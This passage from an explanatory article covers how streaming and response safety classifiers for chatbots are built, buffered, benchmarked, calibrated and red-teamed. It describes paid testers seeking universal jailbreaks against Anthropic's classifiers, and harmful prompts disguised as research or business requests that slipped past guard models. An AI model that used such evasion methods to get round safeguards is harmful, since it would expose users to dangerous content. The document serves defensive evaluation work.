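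Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. So for a long response, how a probe combines its scores may matter as much as the scores themselves.

### Finding the boundary or forecasting the harm

The pharmacy can't use a probe if its chatbot provider doesn't give customers access to the model's activations. It would need a streaming classifier that reads text instead. Developers of such classifiers often handle the prefix problem differently, by giving each prefix its own label.

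One way is to mark where the harm begins, as Alibaba's Qwen team did for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a streaming guard model. According to Lenin and colleagues, the team generated possible continuations from every prefix of each unsafe response. Another guard model scored the results, and the team looked for the earliest prefix from which most continuations were unsafe. A language model then confirmed the choice. Text before that point counts as safe, and text after it as "unsafe" or "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses "controversial" for cases that reasonable policies might treat differently. The guard model counts these cases as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

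The Qwen team also made a version that waits for the finished response, which gives an idea of how much performance drops when a model judges early. On six English test sets, the larger streaming model in strict mode had an average F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 80.4 out of 100, compared with 83.6 for the non-streaming model of the same size.

Marking the boundary doesn't guarantee that a classifier learns to detect it. Lenin and colleagues trained their first version on 144,721 unsafe responses, 98% of which were harmful from the first token. They then tested it on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other never did. The classifier flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless answer. A classifier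 that judged the answers badly would sometimes have done so, so this one was evidently judging the prompt, which both answers shared.

To correct this, the company generated another 106,043 responses. It paired each safe response with an unsafe one that answered the same prompt in similar words, and about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. Training on these taught the classifier to use the response's text, but lowered its scores on standard tests. Lenin and colleagues therefore released a model whose weights are the average of the old and new versions. In an earlier round of this work, the averaged model had a recall of 47.6% on responses that turned harmful midway, compared with 72.6% for the newly trained model alone. Choosing a streaming classifier by its overall score could therefore lead to one that is slower to detect when a response turns harmful.

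Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, propose a different kind of label. Their classifier, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the rest of the response is likely to be. For a selection of prefixes in the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each. A Qwen3Guard model scored every completed response between 0 and 1, and the average became the target for that prefix:

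$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O\big(x,\; y_{\le t},\; \tilde y^{(m)}\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ the prefix, $\tilde y^{(m)}$ one of the $M = 16$ continuations and $O$ the score of the completed response. If 12 continuations scored 1 and the other 4 scored 0, the target would be 0.75. StreamGuard uses the continuations only in training. At runtime, it reads the prefix and predicts the target value directly.

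The researchers give the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A boundary detector may still count this as safe because it contains no instruction yet, but StreamGuard should give it a high score if most of the likely continuations are harmful. StreamGuard should give a neutral opening such as "The" a low score, even if the response later turns out to be dangerous.

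Kavumba and colleagues tested the method on 813 unsafe responses, each already marked with the sentence where the harm begins. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of that sentence.

| | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard did better mainly because it missed fewer responses altogether. The share of late flags was about the same, so the test is only limited evidence that forecasting leads to earlier intervention. Even a flag counted as "on time" may come after the user has read most of a harmful sentence.

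A forecast can stop an answer because of sentences the chatbot would never have written. Kavumba and colleagues checked for this with harmless responses that resemble harmful ones. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of them and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, so StreamGuard didn't catch more harm simply by flagging more of everything. But its forecasts depend heavily on which model writes the imagined continuations. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the unsafe responses on time when only a small Llama model wrote the continuations, and 85.9% when only a small Qwen model did. Using the worst of the 16 scores instead of the average raised the on-time share to 95.1%, but also raised the false-positive rate on the harmless responses to 6.8%.

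### Holding the text or releasing it

Even a good streaming classifier needs some text before it can raise a flag, so the service has to decide what the user sees in the meantime. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 400 tokens. If the service holds the answer until the classifier has checked the finished text, the customer waits eight seconds to see anything, but sees harmful text only if the classifier misses it.

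If the service releases each token as soon as it is generated, the customer doesn't have to wait but sees everything between the start of the harmful content and the flag. Kavumba and colleagues call this the exposure window. With the invented scores above, it would be seven or ten tokens long, depending on which average is used. Stopping the response at the flag prevents the rest from appearing, but the customer may already have read enough for it to cause harm.

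A service can also hold back a short stretch of text, as AWS's filters do by default. Lenin and colleagues recommend this for the most severe harms because their classifier, too, lets some tokens through before it triggers. In the example, a buffer of ten tokens would hide the whole harmful passage and delay the text by a fifth of a second. But a buffer helps only if it is at least as long as the classifier's delay, so a short one would do little when StreamGuard flags a harmful sentence after it has ended.

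*SentGuard* (2026) proposes holding back each sentence until it passes a classifier's check. The classifier reads the finished sentence, together with the prompt and the earlier text, while the chatbot writes the next one. With sentences of 25 tokens, the user would wait about half a second for the first, plus the time for the check. Checking whole sentences avoids judging incomplete ones and requires far fewer checks than scoring each token. But if a sentence becomes harmful only in light of the next one, the user will already have read the first.

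The check itself is usually fast. The streaming classifiers that Kavumba and colleagues compared took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Even the slowest took slightly less time than the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needed to write one token, and less than a tenth of the time the 70-billion-parameter version needed.

Published speeds can understate the delay for each token, though. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token, but they get this figure by checking 64 responses at once in 23.7 milliseconds and dividing by 64. The figure helps estimate how many processors a service needs, but each token's check still takes about 24 milliseconds. A chatbot as fast as the smaller Llama model in Kavumba and colleagues' tests would write two or three tokens in that time, so the classifier would have to check them in small groups to keep up.

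A cascade delays some responses more than others. Most need only the probe, but an escalated response has to pause for the larger classifier unless the service keeps releasing text while that classifier runs. The pharmacy would probably accept such pauses and hold back at least a sentence, because a wrong dose can cause harm even if it is only one or two tokens long. Releasing text immediately is much less risky for a service worried mainly about long technical instructions, because the first ten tokens of a procedure are of little use to anyone.

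## How is accuracy measured, and what do the measurements show?

Developers measure a classifier's accuracy in three main ways. They can run it on a benchmark, a set of examples already labelled harmful or harmless, and count how often it agrees with the labels. They can run it on real traffic and count how often it flags something. They can also pay people to try to get past it, which is called red-teaming. A classifier can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

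### What F1 leaves out

Most published benchmark results for response classifiers are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful examples the classifier flagged, $FP$ the number of harmless examples it flagged, and $FN$ the number of harmful examples it missed. The harmless examples that it correctly did not flag don't appear in the formula.

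The F1 score therefore depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples. The pharmacy's classifier had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On the pharmacy's traffic, where 1% of responses were harmful, its F1 would be 62 out of 100. On a benchmark of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless responses, the same classifier would flag 4,500 of the harmful responses and 50 of the harmless ones, and its F1 would be 94.

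A classifier can also score well on a mostly harmful benchmark by flagging everything. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guard models and smaller classifiers on 79,331 English prompts, 54.7% of which counted as unsafe. A rule that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of 71, higher than eight of the 14. It would also have ranked first, because the researchers ranked the models by recall.

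A classifier can get a high safety score by flagging indiscriminately, so *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that handle text and several other media, also scores utility and reliability. But a combined score can hide a weakness. The guard model OmniGuard-7B had one of the better overall scores, 86.0, but scored only 67.1 for safety.

F1 also depends on the threshold. Suppose a classifier scores every harmful response between 0.3 and 0.45 and every harmless one below 0.2. A threshold of 0.25 would separate the two perfectly, but at 0.5 the classifier flags nothing and its F1 is 0. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard model called LLaDA-Guard, therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds. LLaDA-Guard was competitive with the best existing guard models by that measure, but its lead was clearer in F1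 at a fixed threshold. A deployer might close some of that F1 gap by adjusting a rival model's threshold.

Many users keep the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task, according to Saha (2026) in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*. The models in that article grade the output of AI systems, but the same default is common in guard models. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) instead gives its own guard model a separate threshold for each benchmark, while most of the competing models keep their built-in rule. A deployer can't set thresholds this way because a chatbot's traffic isn't sorted by benchmark.

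### Who decides what is harmful

In Harsh and colleagues' collection, some prompts counted as unsafe because they were written to be harmful. People labelled another 11,553. The remaining 67,521 prompts, or 85% of the total, had scores from Perspective, an older toxicity classifier from Google. The researchers counted a prompt as unsafe if Perspective scored it above 0.5 for any of seven kinds of toxicity. Every harmless example in the benchmark came from this group, so the test mostly measures whether newer classifiers agree with Perspective.

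To see how much the cut-off mattered, Harsh and colleagues moved it and scored the models again. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard:

| Cut-off for "unsafe" | Prompts labelled unsafe | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71.2% | 96.5% | 81.9 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6 |
| 0.7 | 24.5% | 92.3% | 33.8% | 49.4 |

Qwen3Guard flagged the same 67% of prompts each time, and only the labels changed. The researchers defend the middle cut-off by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own figures, F1 peaks at a cut-off of 0.4 for all five models with the highest recall. A high score for the classifiers is also a poor reason to prefer one set of labels, because the labels are meant for testing the classifiers.

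Qwen3Guard came first with a recall of 84%, but only because the researchers counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. If they had counted them as safe, it would have come tenth with a recall of 47%, but its precision would have risen from 69% to 89%.

The low scores also require careful interpretation. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent prompts but only 12% of the profane ones. Harsh and colleagues suggest that it relies on keywords. A simpler explanation is that its standard list of harms doesn't include swearing, so it was following its policy when it let most of the profane prompts through. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had a recall of 25%, but it applies whatever policy it receives, so that figure measures the model and the policy together.

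The researchers also found almost no correlation between a guard model's size and its recall, and concluded that larger models aren't safer. But *Omni-UBench* reports that larger models did better on its tests. A comparison of fourteen models with different policies and training data isn't enough to settle the question. When scoring, Harsh and colleagues left out cases where a model returned an error. In a live service, those texts would be "not evaluated", and the deployer would have to decide whether to show them.

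Human labels have their own errors. Researchers often measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of examples on which the two labellers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for 145 newly written prompts, 135 of them harmful. If two labellers each marked about 93% of the prompts as harmful, they would agree on 87% by chance, and a kappa of 0.89 would mean they disagreed on about two prompts. That is very good agreement, but most of these prompts were deliberate attacks. Labellers would probably disagree more about a case like the advice on jury selection.

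Wrong labels make small differences between scores hard to interpret. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will have an accuracy of 95%, and one that scores 97% has matched some of the mistakes. StreamGuard had a small lead over the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, with an average F1 on responses of 81.9 compared with 80.4. Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard three times and found that its score on each dataset varied by half a point or less. Repeating the training measures how much scores vary by chance between runs, but not how much label errors affect them.

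### Why the same classifier scores 42.5 and 88.9

Kavumba and colleagues' comparison covers six sets of labelled responses. The results for Llama Guard 4, which they took from earlier publications, vary enormously:

| Dataset | Llama Guard 4 | Best classifier | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 42.5 | Qwen3Guard | 70.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 63.7 | NemoGuard | 87.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 66.4 | Qwen3Guard | 79.5 |
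| BeaverTails | 68.6 | Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard | 86.6 |
| HarmBench | 83.3 | Qwen3Guard | 87.2 |
| XSTest-Resp | 88.9 | WildGuard | 94.7 |

Llama Guard's best score, on XSTest-Resp, is 46 points above its worst, on SafeRLHF. About half of that gap comes from the datasets, since even the top score on SafeRLHF is 24 points below the top score on XSTest-Resp. The other half is particular to Llama Guard, which trails the best classifier by 28 points on SafeRLHF but only 6 on XSTest-Resp.

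A likely reason for Llama Guard's result is that the datasets have different policies. Qwen3Guard can be used to check this because its strict and loose modes apply two policies with the same model. For the 8-billion-parameter model that reads finished text, switching from strict to loose lowers F1 on SafeRLHF from 70.5 to 64.2 but raises it on XSTest-Resp from 92.1 to 93.7. The effect is larger on prompts, where the same switch lowers the score on the original Aegis dataset from 91.4 to 76.0 and raises it on ToxicChat from 68.9 to 82.8. Kavumba and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between policies explains a similar pattern in their results on prompts.

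If SafeRLHF's labels are strict, a classifier that flags little would score lower on it, and Llama Guard does seem to flag little. In Young's tests, earlier Llama Guard models cleared 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught at most 22% of harmful ones. Flagging little would be an advantage on XSTest-Resp, which contains harmless responses that share words with dangerous requests. The proportion of harmful examples in each dataset also affects F1, so policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

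Some classifiers also have an advantage because they are tested on datasets from their own developers or from collections used in their training. The team behind WildGuard created XSTest-Resp, where WildGuard ranks first, and NVIDIA made both NemoGuard and Aegis 2.0. StreamGuard was trained on examples from the BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard collections, though not on the test examples. This overlap doesn't explain StreamGuard's lead over the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, because the lead is slightly larger on average on the other three datasets.

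An average over more datasets depends less on any one policy. GuardBench, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has 40 datasets and includes French, German, Italian and Spanish. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the four best Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86% on GuardBench. In other tests, Granite Guardian models had an accuracy of 81% (Young) and an F1 of 73 (Harsh and colleagues). These numbers don't contradict each other, because the versions and measures differ, but a buyer couldn't use them to predict how well a Granite Guardian model would work in a pharmacy.

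### Prompts the classifier hasn't seen

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that developers may have trained their classifiers on them. A classifier that has learned the test examples, or close copies of them, will score better on those examples than on new ones.

Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Some of the new prompts were harmful requests disguised as academic research or ordinary business. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. A version of Granite Guardian had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points. That model and one from NVIDIA sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them.

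The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because the public set included at least 500 harmless prompts, while nearly all the new prompts were harmful. But this difference can't explain the drop. To get 91.0% on the public set, Qwen3Guard must have caught roughly 85% or more of the harmful public prompts, and it can't have caught more than about 36% of the harmful new ones.

The reason for the drop is less clear. Young suggests contamination, meaning that the public prompts may have been in the training data. The new prompts were also better disguised than many of the old ones, so some of the drop may reflect a harder test. Comparing public and new prompts written in the same style would help separate the two explanations. The study's listed sources also add up to 1,545 prompts rather than 1,445, but correcting this bookkeeping error wouldn't eliminate the 57-point gap.

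Young tested only prompts, as did Harsh and colleagues. Their results show that a high benchmark score can be fragile, but neither study measured recall on responses, which may be easier to judge than prompts because any harmful content is already in the text.

### Counting flags in real traffic

Developers need ordinary conversations, rather than a benchmark, to estimate how often a classifier will interrupt ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, to choose their thresholds. Developers usually score the conversations, sort them from highest to lowest, and set the threshold so that the classifier flags the top 0.1%. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, the threshold would fall just below the 100th-highest score.

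Classifiers can be compared fairly by setting each to flag 0.1% of WildChat and measuring how many attacks it stops. At that setting, Anthropic's best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks in the researchers' collection of recorded exchanges.

Measuring the flag rate on general chat is easy because nobody has to label the conversations, but without labels, some of the flagged conversations may really be harmful. A low rate on general chat also doesn't guarantee a low rate for every kind of user. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did, even though both flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

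The next step is a shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on live traffic and records its verdicts but doesn't block anything. Developers can see what it would have done before it affects any users. Anthropic's newest system flagged 0.05% of queries in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

The 0.05% isn't a false-positive rate, because some of the flags may be correct. If $f$ is the flag rate, $P$ the precision and $\pi$ the share of traffic that is harmful, then

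$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{f\,(1-P)}{1-\pi}$$

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags in a million queries. Suppose very little of the traffic is harmful. If all 500 flags were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, and if reviewers found 400 of them correct, it would be about 0.01%. The flag rate is therefore close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate. It doesn't measure recall, because the missed responses are among the 999,500 that the system didn't flag. Cunningham and colleagues blur the distinction between flag rates and false-positive rates in places, for example when they call the 0.1% on WildChat a false-positive rate.

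They also give two flag rates that can both be correct, because they are for different implementations of the same design. Sharma and colleagues reported a rate of 0.38% in 2025 for the original constitutional classifiers. The rate of 0.073% is for a newer implementation that Cunningham and colleagues built for their comparison, with thresholds set on WildChat.

The newest system flags less than a seventh as much traffic as the original, but only about a third less than the newer implementation. The two systems in between flagged 0.038% and 0.036% of traffic, so the newest one flags more than either of them. The rates alone don't show whether the additional flags are false alarms or real misuse.

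Real traffic can also differ a lot from the data used to choose a threshold. The newer implementation and the exchange classifier that followed it both flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but one flagged nearly twice as much of Anthropic's traffic as the other. The traffic rates may also cover different periods, because the paper's appendix attributes them to the first week after deployment, whereas the main text attributes the 0.05% to the month-long shadow deployment.

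### Paying people to break it

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack its systems because benchmarks and ordinary traffic don't show how well a classifier holds up against someone who keeps trying new ways around it. Each tester received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them.

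Cunningham and colleagues used rubric grading to decide whether an answer was detailed enough. They had a model without safeguards answer each question, and a language model turned those answers into a checklist of important information. Language models then graded the testers' answers against the checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that produces harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

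The researchers divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries that testers sent. They excluded testers whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since they might have joined the programme for free access to the model. The last column below gives exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the researchers' counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
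|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Cascade with a probe as the first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The Poisson distribution describes how often rare, independent events occur. For the newest system, the upper limit is the expected number of vulnerabilities, $\lambda$, at which testers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding one or none:

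$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 5.57$$

The lower limit is about 0.025, the value at which they would have only a 2.5% chance of finding at least one. Dividing both limits by 198 gives the interval per thousand queries.

All four intervals overlap. The newest system's rate is about a quarter of the oldest's, but its interval extends almost as high. Two systems can differ in strength even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison helps. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in the oldest and newest systems combined. The newest received 22% of the queries to those two systems and had one of the vulnerabilities. If both had been equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance of the newest having one or none of the 14. The results favour the newest system, but not by enough to rule out luck.

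The real uncertainty is larger because attacks aren't independent. A tester who finds one weakness can look for others nearby, and a few skilled people may account for most of the successes. The hours testers reported don't show steady progress either. On the oldest system, the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and the only vulnerability in the newest system took 30 hours to find.

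Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their checklists, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The combined effect of these changes is unclear. Better information and higher rewards should have made successful attacks more likely. But testers no longer had to spend credits on queries, so they may have sent more queries for each success, which would lower the rate even if the system were no stronger.

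The result also depends on who is attacking. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A count of zero is useful evidence that the participants didn't succeed under the programme's rules, but universal jailbreaks may still exist.

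One clear advantage of red-teaming over a benchmark is that it tests the whole system. During development and testing, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifier worked. A benchmark that runs the classifier alone would miss these bugs.

### What an accuracy claim should state

Anthropic has published advice on safety tests that applies here too. As Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports, the company recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting the set-up so that others can repeat the test. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to define what counts as a pass or a fail and to measure excessive refusals as well as harm. For a response classifier, a published accuracy claim should state at least:

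- the version of the classifier, the languages tested, and whether it read prompts, responses or both
- the policy, who labelled the examples, and how often the labellers disagreed
- the number of correct flags, wrong flags, missed harmful examples and correctly cleared ones, plus any that the classifier failed to evaluate
- the threshold and the data used to choose it
- for real traffic, the dates, whether the system acted on its flags, and how many flags people reviewed and found correct
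- for red-teaming, the definition of a success, the number of attempts and successes, the uncertainty interval, and any changes to the rules between rounds.

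## How far can a single flag be trusted?

Even a reviewer who knew all of that about a classifier could not tell how likely a particular flag is to be correct without also knowing what share of traffic is harmful.

Take a service that produces a million responses, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier with a recall of 95%. The classifier flags 95 of the harmful responses. How many of the other 999,900 it flags depends on its false-positive rate:

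| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Even at 0.05%, five flags in six are wrong. With $r$ for recall, $q$ for the false-positive rate and $\pi$ for the share of traffic that is harmful, precision is

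$$P = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}, \qquad \text{or in odds,} \qquad \frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{r}{q}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Before the flag, the odds that a response is harmful are 1 to 9,999. If the classifier flags 95% of harmful responses and 0.05% of harmless ones, a flag multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.0005, or 1,900, to about 1 to 5. The flag is strong evidence, but harmful responses are so rare that the flagged response is still probably harmless.

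Catching all 100 harmful responses would raise the classifier's precision only from 16% to 17%. A higher share of harmful responses would raise it much more. If 1% of responses were harmful, the same classifier would produce 9,500 correct flags and 495 false alarms, a precision of 95%. So a precision measured on one service doesn't carry over to another, and precision will fall when a service bans its worst users, even if the classifier stays the same.

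Anthropic's self-assessment has a false-positive rate of 1%, according to Zhang and colleagues. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, it would belong in the top row of the table. Harmful conversations are presumably more common than that, because self-assessment looks for many kinds of misuse. If one conversation in 100 were harmful and self-assessment caught 78% of those, about 44% of its flags would be correct, which is good enough for choosing what a person should read next.

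A second classifier can raise precision a lot, but the gain depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's. Suppose it has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it checks the 595 responses flagged at the 0.05% rate. If its mistakes are independent, it confirms about 90 of the 95 correct flags and only 5 of the 500 false alarms, so 95% of the remaining flags are correct. But the false alarms are harmless responses that look harmful, and the second classifier may well flag them for the same reasons. If it confirms half of them, precision reaches only 26%.

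### Does a score of 0.9 mean 90%?

Many classifiers attach a score to each flag. A reviewer can read that score as the probability that the response is harmful only if the classifier is calibrated. For example, 90% of the responses that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.9 are harmful.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They convert each score into a confidence in the verdict, so that a score of 0.1 becomes 90% confidence in "safe". Then they sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

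$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is a bin and $N$ is the total number of verdicts. If a classifier gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and 68 of them (85%) are right, that bin has a gap of 10 percentage points. If it gives another 20 with 60% confidence and 12 are right, that bin has no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 percentage points.

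In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration error of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average error on responses was 11.4%, for MD-Judge, and the highest was 28.0%. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. The models were mostly overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence of 90% or more, and were wrong more often than that implies.

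The calibration error also changed with the chatbot that wrote the responses. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from a Qwen model and 39.4% on answers from a Zephyr model. A deployer who calibrates a classifier and then switches chatbots may have to recalibrate it. A classifier can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. On prompts that used known attack techniques, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 and an ECE of 34.9%.

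These models are from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones aren't obviously better. *Safety Reconstructed* gives Qwen3Guard an ECE of 13.8% and its own LLaDA-Guard 8.8%. LLaDA-Guard works differently from most guard models. It estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, and compares the two. To turn this comparison into a probability, its developers assume that safe and unsafe text are equally common. A deployer can correct for that assumption by multiplying the odds by the real odds of harm. Where one response in 10,000 is harmful, a score of 0.99 becomes

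$$99 \times \frac{1}{9{,}999} \approx 0.0099$$

or a probability of about 1%. Any classifier that developers calibrated on a half-harmful benchmark needs a similar correction before its scores mean much in ordinary traffic.

A low ECE can hide this problem. The classifier from the first example could be 99% confident in each of its 595 flags, of which 16% are correct, and still have an ECE of only 0.05% if it were perfectly calibrated on everything it clears. This is because the flags are such a small part of the million verdicts. A deployer who plans to act on flags should therefore check calibration separately for flagged responses.

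Developers can often repair overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. With a constant of 2, a raw score of 4 gives a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98. The method doesn't change the order of the scores, and it needs only enough labelled examples to choose the constant. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model for text and images that outputs only a label, and temperature scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%.

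The same researchers also tested a guard model that reasons before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. This is probably because, once the model has written an argument for "unsafe", that word is nearly certain to come next. With so few scores in between, a deployer can't make the classifier slightly stricter or more lenient. When the researchers limited the false-positive rate to 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its recall.

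Poor calibration also creates more work for human reviewers. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a small guard model that decided a case alone only if its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise sent the case to a person or a stronger model. The researchers chose the threshold on one set of examples and then applied it to new kinds of input, such as the actions of AI agents. A version without special calibration training was accurate on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer cases and would have sent most to review. A service that measured only the accuracy of automatic decisions could easily choose this version and then overwhelm its reviewers.

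### What each mistake costs

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't settle what a service should do. That also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let $p$ be the probability that a response is harmful. If the service acts, it makes a mistake with probability $1-p$, at a cost of $C_{FP}$. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake with probability $p$, at a cost of $C_{FN}$. Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

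$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The right threshold depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, so any unit of harm will do. A threshold of 0.5 is right if both mistakes are equally bad, which is rarely true.

Different actions need different thresholds because mistakes in them do different amounts of harm. Suppose a wrongful warning does 1 unit of harm, because it briefly annoys the user, and failing to warn someone who is misusing the service does 9. The service should then warn whenever the probability of misuse is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A wrongful ban might do 90 units of harm, because the user loses her work and her access, while leaving a guilty user's account open for now does 10. The threshold for a ban is then 90/(90 + 10), or 90%. A flag with a 16% chance of being correct justifies a warning but is far below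 the threshold for a ban.

Having a person review a flag can be better than banning automatically or ignoring the flag. If a flag has a 16% chance of being correct, the expected cost of a ban is 0.84 × 90, or about 76, and the expected cost of doing nothing is 0.16 × 10, or 1.6. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.6. If each review costs 1, the service should ignore flags with a probability below 10%, send those between 10% and about 99% to a reviewer, and ban automatically above that.

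The numbers are invented, and people will disagree about real ones. A provider that counts only its own losses will set $C_{FP}$ too low, because a wrongful ban mostly harms the user. The formula also works only if $p$ is a calibrated probability. A service that compares an overconfident score of 0.95 with a threshold of 0.90 will ban people without enough evidence.

### What reviewers don't see

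Reviewers can find out how trustworthy a classifier's flags are by reading the flagged responses. If they read all 595 and find 95 harmful, the classifier's precision is about 16%. But they still don't know its recall, because they haven't read the 999,405 responses it cleared, which might include 5 harmful ones or 5,000.

A random sample of cleared responses is of limited help in estimating recall. Reviewers would have to read about 200,000 on average to find one of the 5 missed responses. If they read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, up to 0.1% of all cleared responses could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. That would be about 1,000 missed responses, so recall could be as low as 9%.

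Reviewers can find more misses by sampling more heavily from responses that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They can also insert known harmful responses and count how many the classifier catches, though this measures recall only for the kinds of harm they thought to include. A detector that works differently can also find misses, as self-assessment has done at Anthropic.

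A service that has good estimates of recall and the false-positive rate from elsewhere can work out how much harm there is from the flag rate alone. The flag rate $f$ is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

$$f = r\pi + q(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{f-q}{r-q}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. In the example, 595 flags in a million make a flag rate of 0.0595%, so

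$$\pi = \frac{0.000595-0.0005}{0.95-0.0005} \approx 0.0001$$

which is the correct answer, 100 harmful responses in a million.

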